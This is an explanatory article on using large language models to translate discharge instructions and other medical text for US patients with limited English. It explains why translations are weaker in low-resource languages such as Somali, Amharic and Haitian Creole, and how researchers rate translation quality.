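# Large language models as medical translators for speakers of low-resource languages

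## What happens to patients whose clinic does not work in their language?

Hospitals treat medical translation and interpreting as separate professions. Translators train to render medical documents accurately in another language, while interpreters carry meaning between patient and clinician in real time (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, 2026). So a patient can have an interpreter on the phone for a whole visit and still go home with written instructions in English. Large language models, the general text generators behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can translate those instructions in seconds. Whether a hospital should give patients the result depends on how good the translation is and on what patients get today.

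Several kinds of text need translation. Discharge instructions explain what was wrong, how to manage at home, which medicines have changed and which symptoms mean the patient should return to the hospital. Medication directions give the dose and timing. Consent forms, which the patient signs, describe a procedure and its risks. Portal messages are the notes and test results that a clinic sends through its website or app. Education leaflets explain a disease or a device in general terms.

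Professional translation is more practical for text that a hospital can reuse. The hospital writes a leaflet once and can pay a translator once, but a physician may type a discharge instruction for one patient on the afternoon that patient leaves. Discharge instructions can also come from templates, however. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) sampled 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Of these, 27 came from templates, six were free text and one mixed the two. They ranged from 76 to 1,177 words.

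### Who the patients are

The US term for this group is people with limited English proficiency, meaning anyone aged five or over who is recorded in Census Bureau surveys as speaking English less than "very well". Using 2023 Census data, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reports 27.6 million such people, or 8.7% of that age group, in *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). The figure in medical papers is more often 25 million, probably from older Census estimates. Neither figure includes Puerto Rico, which has another 2.3 million. Most of the 27.6 million are immigrants, but about 19% are US-born, including speakers of Native American languages.

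The Census question is an imperfect measure of whether patients can read a discharge sheet, because it asks about speaking and one member of a household may answer for another. Its cutoff still works reasonably well for written English. Census researchers compared the answers with results from a 2003 national literacy test. People who said they spoke English "very well" averaged in the "intermediate" band, as did people who spoke only English. Those who said "well" averaged "basic", and those below that averaged "below basic".

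Spanish speakers make up 64% of the group. The table lists some of the other languages, using figures the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights compiled.

| Census language group | Speak it at home | Limited English proficiency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 43,369,734 | 17,596,557 | 41% |
| Chinese (incl. Mandarin, Cantonese) | 3,531,221 | 1,819,877 | 52% |
| Vietnamese | 1,570,595 | 899,290 | 57% |
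| Tagalog (incl. Filipino) | 1,803,005 | 544,023 | 30% |
| Arabic | 1,423,225 | 483,682 | 34% |
| Haitian | 973,378 | 405,876 | 42% |
| Amharic, Somali, or other Afro-Asiatic | 611,987 | 236,844 | 39% |
| Bengali | 453,191 | 186,264 | 41% |
| Armenian | 244,896 | 101,727 | 42% |

The numbers drop quickly after Spanish, but excluding speakers of Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Korean, Tagalog, Arabic and Russian still leaves about 5.3 million people, spread over dozens of languages. Some of those languages are not listed separately in the data. The Census Bureau puts Somali in a group with Amharic, for example, so a hospital cannot learn from this table how many Somali speakers need help.

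### How much harm comes from language itself

Patients with limited English do worse on many measures. Alisa Khan and colleagues found in 2020 that hospitalized children were twice as likely to be harmed by their medical care if their parents had limited English, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. In a 2023 national survey by KFF, a health policy research group, 34% of adults with limited English rated their physical health fair or poor, compared with 19% of adults proficient in English. Patients with limited English also have more emergency visits and readmissions, according to *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025).

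Not all of that is due to language. In the same KFF survey, 33% of adults with limited English had no health insurance, compared with 7% of those proficient in English, and people without insurance tend to have worse health whatever language they speak. A better test would remove the language barrier and keep everything else the same. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights cites several studies that come close to this. Alicia Fernandez and colleagues studied insured Latino patients with diabetes. Those with limited English had poorer control of their blood sugar, but the gap disappeared among those whose doctor spoke Spanish. Elisabeth Wilson and colleagues found that patients with limited English were more likely to be confused about how to take a medicine, to struggle with its label, or to have a bad reaction because they had misunderstood the instructions. That gap also closed when doctor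 and patient shared a language. These findings are not proof, because patients who find a doctor who speaks their language may differ from others in ways nobody recorded, but they are hard to explain by poverty.

These studies concern speech, but patients with a same-language doctor or a bedside interpreter may still get their paperwork in English. The most direct evidence on written text in the Commission's report comes from insurance letters. A study of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, found that Illinois enrollees with limited English were more than five times as likely as others to lose their coverage at renewal. Of those with limited English, 99% said the renewal notice had come in English and 85% said they needed help reading it. KFF's survey suggests similar problems with clinical text. In it, 27% of adults with limited English reported trouble filling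 a prescription or understanding how to use it, and 30% had trouble understanding a provider's instructions.

### What hospitals provide now

Papers in this literature, including one by Wu and colleagues, repeatedly state that only 8% of patients who prefer a language other than English receive discharge instructions in that language. The figure comes from Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, who examined the records of 200 adults sent home from one New England hospital between 2017 and 2022. Half preferred English. The researchers matched each of the other 100 to an English speaker with the same diagnosis and a similar age. All 100 English speakers had instructions in their preferred language, compared with eight of the others.

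Eight people is a small base for a statistic that has traveled this far. With 100 records, the usual margin of error runs from about 3% to 15%. The sampling matters as well. The researchers drew 20 records from each of five language groups, and the results were uneven:

| Preferred language | Instructions in that language |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 of 20 |
| Haitian Creole | 2 of 20 |
| Cape Verdean Creole | 1 of 20 |
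| Vietnamese | 1 of 20 |
| All others (including Arabic, Somali and Tigrinya) | 0 of 20 |

The 8% figure counts each group equally, so it is not the hospital's overall rate. If Spanish speakers outnumber the rest there, as they do nationally, the overall rate is likely somewhat higher. But the hospital has a national reputation for health equity, and others may do worse. Austad and colleagues mention one other measurement, a baseline of 18% at a large urban children's hospital. Fewer than one in five at the two hospitals measured is therefore a better summary of what is known than 8%.

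The same study found a problem that translation alone would not fix. Physicians rated the content of the instructions, regardless of language. Overall quality was almost identical for the two groups, but the advice on when to seek help was less thorough for patients who did not prefer English, with 80.5% of a perfect score compared with 88.8% for those who did. The score was 74% for Haitian Creole speakers and 72% for Cape Verdean Creole speakers. Whether or not they preferred English, patients received text at an eighth- to ninth-grade reading level, above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association suggests.

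Austad and colleagues blame delay and cost for the missing translations. In the workflow that Lopez and colleagues describe, a staff member files a request and the hospital assigns a translator, who works from scratch or from a template, sometimes with software that recalls earlier translations of similar sentences. In some hospitals a second translator reviews the draft. The first translator then fixes the formatting and delivers the document. Many hospitals have too few translators to meet demand and send work to outside companies, which can add further delay. Martos and colleagues report that the process takes 90 to 120 minutes at best and more commonly several days, so a patient who is leaving the same afternoon will usually go home before the translation is ready.

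According to 2013 data cited by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, 35% of US hospitals, and about one in four of those in the areas with the greatest need, offered no language services. Access may have improved since then. More recently, the Commission's staff looked at 153 hospital websites and found some form of translation on 18.3% of them. Most sites (87.6%) offered another way to get language help, such as a phone number, but finding it often meant clicking through several pages of English.

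### Why speakers of less common languages fare worst

About one in ten of those hospital websites had a built-in translation for the most common non-English language in its county. One of the 153 hospitals had one for the second most common language, and none had one for the third.

One problem is that interpreters for less common languages are hard to find. The director of language services at Mount Sinai, a large New York hospital system, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that interpreters for Spanish, Russian, Mandarin and Bangla were easy to get, while those for Quechua, Fulani, Uzbek, Sylheti and certain Arabic dialects were extremely hard to get. For some Indigenous languages of Mexico and Central America, so few people interpret into English that conversations have to go through Spanish first. The Commission also contacted 121 community organizations for a survey. Only 20 replied,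 and most of those said that Spanish speakers were well served but speakers of less common languages were not. The witnesses and organizations mainly discussed interpreters. The Commission did not count translators, but they are probably no easier to find, since they also need professional command of both languages.

Money is also a bigger obstacle for documents than for conversations. A telephone service can share a handful of interpreters among clients nationwide, and one witness told the Commission that such companies cover more than 350 languages. Local use has to justify the cost of a translated document. A hospital that translates its asthma leaflet into Spanish may spread the fee over thousands of families, while a Somali version might serve a few dozen, and a scarce translator may well charge more per page. Federal rules allow for this by not always treating written translation into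 a less common language as a reasonable step.

Hospitals also get the language wrong. A program manager in a western county told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that health services there treated Farsi and Dari as one language and called the wrong interpreters. Staff assume that Mam speakers from Guatemala know Spanish. Mixteco has more than 50 variants, and speakers of one often cannot follow another. Other patients cannot read the language they speak. Few native speakers of Wolof read or write it, for example, so even a well-translated Wolof leaflet would help almost nobody.

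### Where software comes in

Patients and their families already use machine translation to communicate with doctors. Zahra Rahimi, who came to the United States from Afghanistan as a teenager, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that she used Google Translate to explain symptoms to the doctor when her family needed care.

Neural machine translation uses a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) built and trained only to translate, like the systems behind Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator. It was the leading technology until 2023, according to Lopez and colleagues, but it has trouble with specialist terms and with the context of longer passages.

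A large language model is trained to produce text of all kinds and translates when asked. It can take in a whole document at once and simplify the wording as it translates, but it can also "hallucinate", or insert plausible material that is not in the original.

Both learn from existing text, so they tend to be weaker in languages that have little of it. A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train software on, however many people speak it. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, roughly ten times as many as Dutch, but far less text on the web. Somali has about as many speakers as Dutch but only a small fraction of its digital text. Nearly all studies count Somali as low-resource, while some count Bengali as low-resource and others as medium-resource. Lopez and colleagues give Quechua and Yorùbá as examples of low-resource languages, and Yorùbá has tens of millions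 of speakers.

The shortage also exists within single hospitals. To adapt a neural translation system to their hospital's vocabulary, Martos and colleagues fed it professionally translated documents, of which they had 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. The vendor had not enabled this adaptation for Somali.

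## How does a language model translate, and why does it do worse in some languages?

A discharge sheet might say, "Take your antibiotic, amoxicillin 500 mg, twice a day, do not put weight on your left leg, and call us if you see blood in your stool." To translate this, a language model turns the text into numbers and computes which piece of text is likely to come next, writing the translation one piece at a time without a dictionary to look words up in.

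### From English to the target language

A language model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 entries. Developers usually build the list by running a program over a large sample of text. The program starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together, until the list is long enough. Frequent strings therefore become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. "Blood" is probably one token, and "amoxicillin" is probably several.

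The model then replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. Each layer adjusts every vector based on others in the text. "Stool" starts with the same vector whether it means a seat or feces, but the word "blood" nearby shifts it toward the second meaning. Training also tends to give similar vectors to words with similar uses, both within and across languages, and translation relies on this similarity.

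Finally, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token of the translation. It adds one to the text and repeats the calculation, until it produces a marker for the end. For a source text x and a translation made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The software can either always choose the most probable token or choose partly at random. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, compared 15 models on 22 language pairs. In their early runs, increasing the randomness clearly lowered the translation scores for every pair, and removing it slightly raised nearly all of them.

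The probability of each fragment depends on what the model has already written. If the first fragment belongs to the wrong word, the most likely next fragment is the one that completes that word. The translation can therefore read smoothly but contain an error.

### Paired text and single-language text

Neural translation systems and large language models both work roughly this way, but developers train them on different material. A neural translation system usually has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. It learns almost everything it can do from sentences paired with human translations. During training, developers adjust the system's internal numbers to make the human translation of each sentence more probable.

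Developers train a large language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it in documents written in a single language. The model learns most of its Somali, for example, from text that is only in Somali. But some web pages contain the same content in two languages, and developers usually later train the model on instructions and good answers, which can include translations.

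Learning from single-language text helps where paired text is scarce, because single-language text is easier to find. A model can learn from Somali text alone what a well-formed Somali sentence looks like, but it needs some evidence connecting Somali to English to learn which Somali word matches "antibiotic". The danger is that a translation can be fluent but wrong, and a reader who sees only the translation has no easy way to notice.

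Qian and Scherrer tested two versions of NLLB, a translation-only system that Meta built for 200 languages. Its vocabulary covered the tested languages more evenly than the vocabularies of models trained mainly on English and Chinese, and its scores varied less between language pairs. But Google Translate and Tower-Plus, a large language model with extra training for translation, scored highest for most pairs. Translation-only systems and large language models are also merging. Qian and Scherrer treat Google Translate as a language model because Google says that such models now support it.

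### A small share of the web

Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, list how much of Common Crawl is in each of the eight languages they tested.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Resource level in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.48% | High |
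| Chinese (simplified) | 6.18% | High |
| Spanish | 4.41% | High |
| Vietnamese | 1.08% | High |
| Korean | 0.80% | Medium |
| Arabic | 0.67% | Medium |
| Tagalog | 0.008% | Low |
| Haitian Creole | 0.003% | Low |

More people in the United States speak Tagalog at home than Vietnamese, but Vietnamese's share of the archive is 135 times Tagalog's. Spanish's share is almost 1,500 times Haitian Creole's. If writers used a medical word equally often in both languages, there would be about 70 examples in the Haitian Creole pages for every 100,000 in the Spanish pages.

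These percentages are only a rough guide to what a model has learned from. Common Crawl says it uses an automatic detector to identify each page's language, and such detectors are less reliable for small languages. The crawler also misses sites, which is why Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to send in web addresses. Developers also choose their own mix of languages. Arabic made up 4.65% of the training text for the open model BLOOMZ, according to Qian and Scherrer, which is about seven times its share of the archive.

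### Few paired medical texts

According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), developers often have millions of paired sentences for languages such as English and German, but may have thousands or fewer for low-resource pairs. Even a larger collection can lack medical vocabulary. The English–Nepali collection in *Pivot Language for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2025) has 569,000 sentences, but almost all come from the documentation of the Linux operating system, so a system trained on all of them could still never encounter a word for "stool".

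Hospitals cannot easily supply the missing data from their own files. Martos and colleagues found that these files hold few professional translations, even in Chinese. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) describes the result as several compounding problems: too little data, data from the wrong field, and noisy data.

Training on text from outside medicine probably explains many of the cases where a model chooses the wrong sense of a word. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google Translate translated "mass" into an Amharic word for a collection of things. The paper suggests that general training data may include sentences where "mass" means a collection but none where it means a lump.

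### Words in many pieces

A tokenizer turns frequent strings into single tokens, so it splits words into more pieces when their language was rare in its sample text. According to Somide, GPT-5's tokenizer produces 1.22 tokens per word for English, 1.64 for Hausa, 1.87 for Swahili and 8.97 for Amharic, which has its own script. Users pay by the token and models write one token at a time, so an Amharic translation costs more and takes longer. Somide calculates that Amharic uses 7.4 times as many tokens as English, which is probably too high for a whole document because the ratio compares single words, and Amharic puts into one word what English spreads over several. But *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared whole sentences across ten models and still found that low-resource languages generally needed several times as many tokens as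 English.

A tokenizer's design, as well as scarce text, can cause it to split words into many tokens. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), a new English–Nepali tokenizer used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word, and adding more Nepali text did not lower that number. The cause was a rule, first used for GPT-2, that cuts text wherever a character is not a letter. Nepali script writes many vowels as marks that the Unicode standard does not classify as letters, so the rule cut words at every vowel sign. Other design choices can reduce splitting. Google's Gemma 4, for example, needs only 3.04 tokens per Amharic word.

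It is less clear whether splitting makes a model less accurate. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models on five exam subjects, mostly in African languages. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy was lower where words took more tokens, though only 24 of the results were statistically significant. The paper also notes that languages with little training text tend to have more tokens per word, so the pattern may partly reflect the shortage of text. Somide found practically no correlation (0.039) between token cost and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. Wolof and Swahili split almost equally well, but GPT-4o averaged 37% on tests in Wolof and 74% in Swahili. It averaged 59% in Amharic, which had by far the worst splitting of the 15.

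With 15 languages, only a correlation above roughly 0.5 would have been statistically significant, so Somide's result does not rule out a modest effect. Neither study tested translation. Still, the Wolof and Amharic results suggest that scarce text does more harm than splitting words into many tokens. This is plausibly because once a model has written the first few tokens of a familiar word, the rest are nearly certain, so a word split into nine tokens does not carry nine equal chances of error. The risk is greater for a rare word, because the model may have seen too few examples to assemble the tokens correctly.

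### Unsettled words, dialects and spelling

Some languages have no single accepted word for a medical concept. Translators may borrow the English term, coin a new one or describe the concept in a phrase, so a model has fewer examples of each to learn from. Anyaegbuna and colleagues checked how many of 213 English medical terms four models left in English when translating patient leaflets. The share was 68% in Tagalog and 17% to 25% in the other seven languages, where much of it was probably names, abbreviations and words spelled the same in both languages.

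Leaving a term in English is not always an error. Filipino doctors and patients use many English medical words, and a newly coined Tagalog term might confuse more people than "chemotherapy" does. But a patient who knows little English may not understand the English term, and the model has no information about who will read the page.

Medical words in Haitian Creole can come from French or English. Creole spells its French-derived words by sound, so "vaccin" becomes "vaksen". Anyaegbuna and colleagues found that only 1% of a list of French medical terms appeared in the Creole translations, and concluded that the models mostly used English-derived vocabulary. The result does not support that conclusion, because the count required the exact French spelling, and a translation full of French-derived words could have scored close to zero.

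Dialects divide the training text further. Most formal Arabic writing is in Modern Standard Arabic, which people learn at school. At home they speak Moroccan, Egyptian, Levantine or another variety, which differ in everyday words, including words for symptoms. A model trained mostly on formal text tends to produce it. Anyaegbuna and colleagues did not separate the varieties, so their Arabic results may not apply to a patient who reads the standard form poorly.

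Spelling has a similar effect. Yorùbá marks tone with accents, which people often leave out online. Without them, the words for "husband", "hoe" and "vehicle" look identical. When writers spell a word in several ways, the model has fewer examples of each spelling.

### Web text that is itself machine translation

Some of the text in small languages came from older translation software. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) gathered 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages and counted how many languages each translated sentence appeared in. The average was 4.0 in the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 in the ten with the least. Sentences that appeared in eight or more languages also scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than those that appeared in only two. People rarely pay to have a page of lifestyle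 tips translated into so many languages, so software probably produced most of these translations.

The quality check covered only pairs of major languages, so the conclusion about small ones is partly inference. The pages also date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots made mass translation even easier. More recently, volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues ran every non-English edition through a filter meant for messy web text, and it removed a large percentage of the content.

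A model trained on pages translated by earlier software can learn that software's errors as normal usage. If enough pages use the wrong word for "antibiotic", the model becomes likely to use it too.

### Help from related languages

Despite these problems, a model can translate Haitian Creole with some success because it can carry over much of what it learned in other languages. Hindi and Nepali share a script and many words, so they share tokens, and training on Hindi adjusts some of the same numbers that the model uses for Nepali. Training on French helps with Haitian Creole, despite the different spelling, and training on English and Spanish helps with Tagalog, which has many words from both. Facts that do not depend on the language, such as that amoxicillin is a medicine, also carry over.

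Anyaegbuna and colleagues had the models translate leaflets and then translate them back into English. Software scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, giving 0.955 for Haitian Creole, 0.954 for Spanish and 0.937 for Korean. These scores do not rise and fall with the amount of text in each language, since Korean's share of Common Crawl is more than 250 times Haitian Creole's. The researchers warn that such a score can miss a wrong dose or a missing "not". The scores also don't show what human reviewers find in these languages.

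Models also tend to translate worse between languages that are less alike. Qian and Scherrer found lower scores for Chinese to French than for French to Italian, although all three languages have plenty of text. In most of the models they tested, scores were lower for language pairs whose grammars differed more. These are correlations, and other differences between the pairs could explain some of the pattern.

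Transfer is weaker across scripts, because two languages with different alphabets share few tokens. It can also do harm, since a model with little Dari text may fill the gaps with Farsi. Transfer also cannot supply a word that the model has never connected to its meaning. Nigatu and colleagues translated English into Arabic and then into Amharic or Tigrinya, which are both related to Arabic. This resolved some ambiguities. For example, direct translation had turned a disease that was "progressing" into one that was improving, and going through Arabic corrected this. It did not correct errors where the system lacked the medical term in the target language.

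### One sentence, six kinds of error

The table applies six kinds of error to the discharge sentence from the start, with the most likely causes of each.

| Error | What the patient might read | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Take 500 mg twice a day", with no drug name, or "put weight on your left leg" | Rare terms, few paired medical texts |
| Invented words | A made-up word in place of "amoxicillin", or "twice a day with food" | Rare words in many pieces, a general model's tendency to elaborate |
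| Wrong word sense | "Call us if you see blood on your chair" | Paired text from other fields |
| Untranslated English | "Antibiotic" and "stool" left in English | Unsettled medical vocabulary |
| Wrong dialect or register | A formal word for "stool" that the patient has never heard | Dialects, mostly formal training text |
| Fluent text that says something else | "Take your insecticide twice a day" | Good grammar but weak links between languages, poor translations in the training text |

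Several of these errors have appeared in real translations. Nigatu and colleagues ran 1,000 sentences from health websites and hospital discharge summaries through Google Translate, half into Amharic and half into Tigrinya. Native speakers rated the results, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings. One Amharic instruction left out "amoxicillin" but kept the dose. "Strict non-weight bearing" became "strict weight bearing", and "stool" was translated as the word for a small chair. In Tigrinya, "antibiotic" was consistently translated as "insecticide", so one patient would have read that they were going home with insecticide to take by mouth.

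Some of the mistakes suggest that the system had captured a word's general meaning but not its exact meaning. In Tigrinya, "diarrhea" became "vomiting" and "fever" became "coughing". Words like these occur in similar sentences, so their vectors may be hard to tell apart when there are few training examples. These mistakes are more dangerous than the one involving the chair, because a patient can see that the chair makes no sense.

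Other errors came from differences in customs and idiom. The system changed "pounds" to "kilograms" but kept the number, so a warning about weight above 5 pounds became one about weight above 5 kilograms, or 11 pounds. Perhaps human translators in the training pairs had often converted both the unit and the number, and the system learned to change only the unit. The phrase "wean down this medication" became an instruction about cutting off breasts in Amharic.

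Google does not publish what data it trains on, so matching a cause to a particular error is partly guesswork. A lost negation is especially hard to trace because it also occurs in common language pairs such as English and German, though probably less often.

### What context and instructions change

Many translation systems process one sentence at a time because their training pairs are single sentences. But discharge sheets are full of fragments whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. Nigatu and colleagues found a sheet headed "General Discharge Instructions" where the Tigrinya translated "discharge" with a word for fluid, specifically blood, flowing out of the body. Given the whole page, a system has plenty of evidence that the patient is leaving a hospital. Similarly, if "Keep it raised" follows the sentence about the left leg, an Arabic translation needs the feminine form of "it"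 because the Arabic word for "leg" is feminine, and a system translating that sentence alone has no way to determine this.

A large language model can also follow instructions about the translation, because it receives the instructions and the document as one sequence of tokens. A user can add that the reader is a woman from Morocco, that drug names should also appear in English letters, or that the text should suit someone with six years of school. Each addition changes the probabilities of the words that follow. A system that accepts only a source sentence can't take such requests.

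The same flexibility makes translations less faithful to the original. The model produces a likely continuation of its input, which is not always a complete translation. Qian and Scherrer had to write new prompts because some models added explanations to their translations or gave explanations instead. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, gave GPT-4o and two other general models two fictional medical summaries to translate and told them to lose no information. Overall, the general models matched a professional translation's wording less closely than translation tools did, which Li and colleagues attribute to paraphrasing. Paraphrasing is harmless when it preserves the meaning, but it makes omissions harder to spot because a reviewer cannot match the two texts phrase by phrase.

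Nothing in the generation step requires the model to translate every source sentence. If it skips the warning about blood in the stool, the rest of the translation can still read naturally. Translation-only systems can also omit text. Google Translate reduced one of Nigatu and colleagues' sentences, about improving symptoms and a move to rehabilitation, to its opening word, "Thankfully". General models may be more likely to add material, though, because their developers also train them to be helpful, and in most conversations helpful answers explain things.

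Nigatu and colleagues got both good and bad results when they asked Llama 4, a general model from Meta, to reword English sentences before Google Translate processed them. Llama 4 replaced "adhesions", which had been translated as a word for glue, with "tissue bands", and Google Translate then conveyed the meaning. It also converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kilograms. But when it reworded a sentence about a patient's "stump" that did not mention the limb, the translation referred to the remaining part of the hand, so a patient who had lost a foot would have gone home with instructions for a hand.

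## How is the quality of a medical translation measured?

Two good translators will word the same discharge sheet differently, so it has no single correct translation. Researchers therefore either ask people to rate a translation or use software to compare it with another text, usually a professional translation. Software is cheap and consistent, but the usual automatic scores do not measure whether a mistake could hurt the patient.

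### Four ratings from 1 to 5

Most clinical studies rate translations on four scales. The table shows the versions from *Machine or Human?* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2017), a test of a phone app that translated diabetes advice. Other studies use close variants. A high severity score is good, despite the name.

| Score | Fluency | Adequacy | Meaning | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reads like a newspaper | All information kept | Same as the original | No effect on care |
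| 4 | Few grammar errors | 75% kept | Almost the same | Unclear effect |
| 3 | Several errors, but understandable | 50% kept | Partly the same | Delays needed care |
| 2 | Marginal | 25% kept | Misleading addition or omission | Impairs care |
| 1 | Not understandable | Nothing kept | Totally different | Dangerous |

Suppose a doctor's instruction sheet reads "Do not take this medicine with food", and the translation means "Take this medicine with food". A rater would probably give the translation 5 for fluency, perhaps 4 for adequacy, since most of the content is still there, and 1 for meaning. The severity rating depends on the medicine, but 2 is plausible if food stops the body from absorbing it. The mean of the four ratings is 3, the middle of the scale, even though the translation reverses the doctor's instruction.

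Adequacy and meaning scores differ most when a translation adds something. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (2016), an earlier study by the same three researchers, a translation with extra content could still score high on adequacy if it kept everything in the original. A misleading addition should lower the meaning score, which makes that score important for language models because they tend to elaborate. But raters may also mark down an addition that helps. The 2017 test included the question "What should they be?", referring to blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol. The professional Spanish translator replaced "they" with "my numbers" and got 3.67 for meaning, while the app's literal version got 4.33.

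Martos and colleagues gave their raters examples for the severity scale. Translating "nasogastric tube" as "test tube" scores 1, translating "changes in sensation" as "changes in poetry" scores 2, and replacing "limping" with an unintelligible word scores 3. They count any score from 1 to 3 as a clinically impactful error, but not a score of 4, which means the effect is unclear. When translators could not tell whether an error mattered, two pediatricians rescored it.

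### Counting errors

The Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework, or MQM, replaces the overall impression with a list of errors. Raters mark each error in the text, name its type (such as omission, mistranslation or grammar) and grade how serious it is. Each grade carries penalty points, and projects can set their own. A common choice is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, with the score adjusted for length:

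MQM score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

A 250-word sheet would score 90 with either one critical error or 25 minor errors. Like a mean rating, the total doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the list of errors does.

Marking errors this way takes training. Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023) found in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* that the full framework was too hard for bilingual non-specialists. In their simplified version, raters assessing adequacy highlight additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated words, then give the sentence a score from 0 to 100.

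### Who rates, and how well raters agree

Translators are best able to spot language errors, clinicians to judge harm, and patients or relatives to say what they would understand. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) used all three groups in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, with 12 linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers across six languages. Only the linguists rated adequacy and fluency.

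For *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) recruited 20 volunteers, deliberately excluding health workers and language professionals. The volunteers read each translated instruction and explained in English what it meant, and a clinician set the severity score from that explanation. The volunteers found errors in 6% of Spanish instructions and 18% of Chinese ones, while professional translators in an earlier study had found 8% and 19%. The two studies used different instructions, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that ordinary readers can find gross errors.

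All of these raters also read English, though, so they can sometimes guess the English phrase behind a bad translation. A patient who needs the translation cannot do this, so bilingual raters' ratings are probably somewhat generous.

Raters often disagree about the quality of a translation. Brewster and colleagues measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in the ratings come almost entirely from the translations and near 0 when they come from the raters. It ranged from 0.50 for Arabic to 0.77 for Armenian, with Somali at 0.61. The statistic also rises when the translations differ widely in quality, as the Armenian ones did, so the higher value doesn't necessarily mean that the Armenian raters were more careful.

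High agreement between raters can also mean little. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians' and interpreters' mean scores never differed by more than 0.1, but nearly every rating was a 5. Chen and colleagues reported agreement of 0.92 and 0.97, but on only three sentences and using Cronbach's alpha, which doesn't account for whether one rater is always stricter than another.

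For less common languages, researchers may struggle to find enough raters to check agreement. Wu and colleagues had one translator per language. In *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two trained native speakers per language scored the same 300 translated news sentences. The two raters' rankings correlated at 0.78 for Kikuyu but only 0.11 for Zulu, so the researchers excluded Zulu from their test data.

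Raters who know which version came from a machine may mark it down, so most studies don't tell them. Martos and colleagues also had the same translator score both versions of a text, but not consecutively. Chen and colleagues, whose app spoke its translations aloud, converted the human translators' recordings into a synthetic voice. Such blinding is imperfect because stilted wording can reveal which version came from a machine.

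### Compared with a professional

A mean score of 4.2 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what a human translator would have scored. A study that assumed professional translations were perfect would hold software to a standard that the hospital's own vendor does not meet. In Brewster and colleagues' study, professional Armenian translations averaged 3.6 for overall quality. Martos and colleagues found at least one clinically impactful error in 20 of 34 professionally translated Chinese instructions.

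Without professional translations for comparison, it is also hard to tell whether high scores reflect good translations or lenient raters, which is a weakness of the near-perfect scores that Carreras Tartak and colleagues reported. The comparison should use the kind of professional translation a hospital would buy. Vashisht, Ward and Muehlhausen (2026), in *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L*, used the official, formally validated translations of a health questionnaire. That suits a questionnaire, but few discharge sheets are translated with such care. Even a professional translation may not be independent of the software, because translators commonly start from a machine draft, as Li, Zhou and colleagues point out.

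Once a study has both versions, it needs a rule for deciding whether the machine translation is good enough. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small study can miss a large difference. Anyaegbuna and colleagues found no significant difference between high- and low-resource languages (p = 0.066). They acknowledge that this does not show equivalence, but they also describe the Haitian Creole results as "equivalent".

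In a non-inferiority test, researchers decide in advance the largest shortfall they would accept, called the margin. They then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference, the range of values compatible with the data, stays within that margin. Martos and colleagues set theirs at 0.2 points on the five-point scale. For Spanish adequacy, the professional translations scored 0.08 higher, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.19, so the machine translations passed. For meaning, the difference was also 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.20, reaching the margin, so the machine translations failed even though the difference was not statistically significant.

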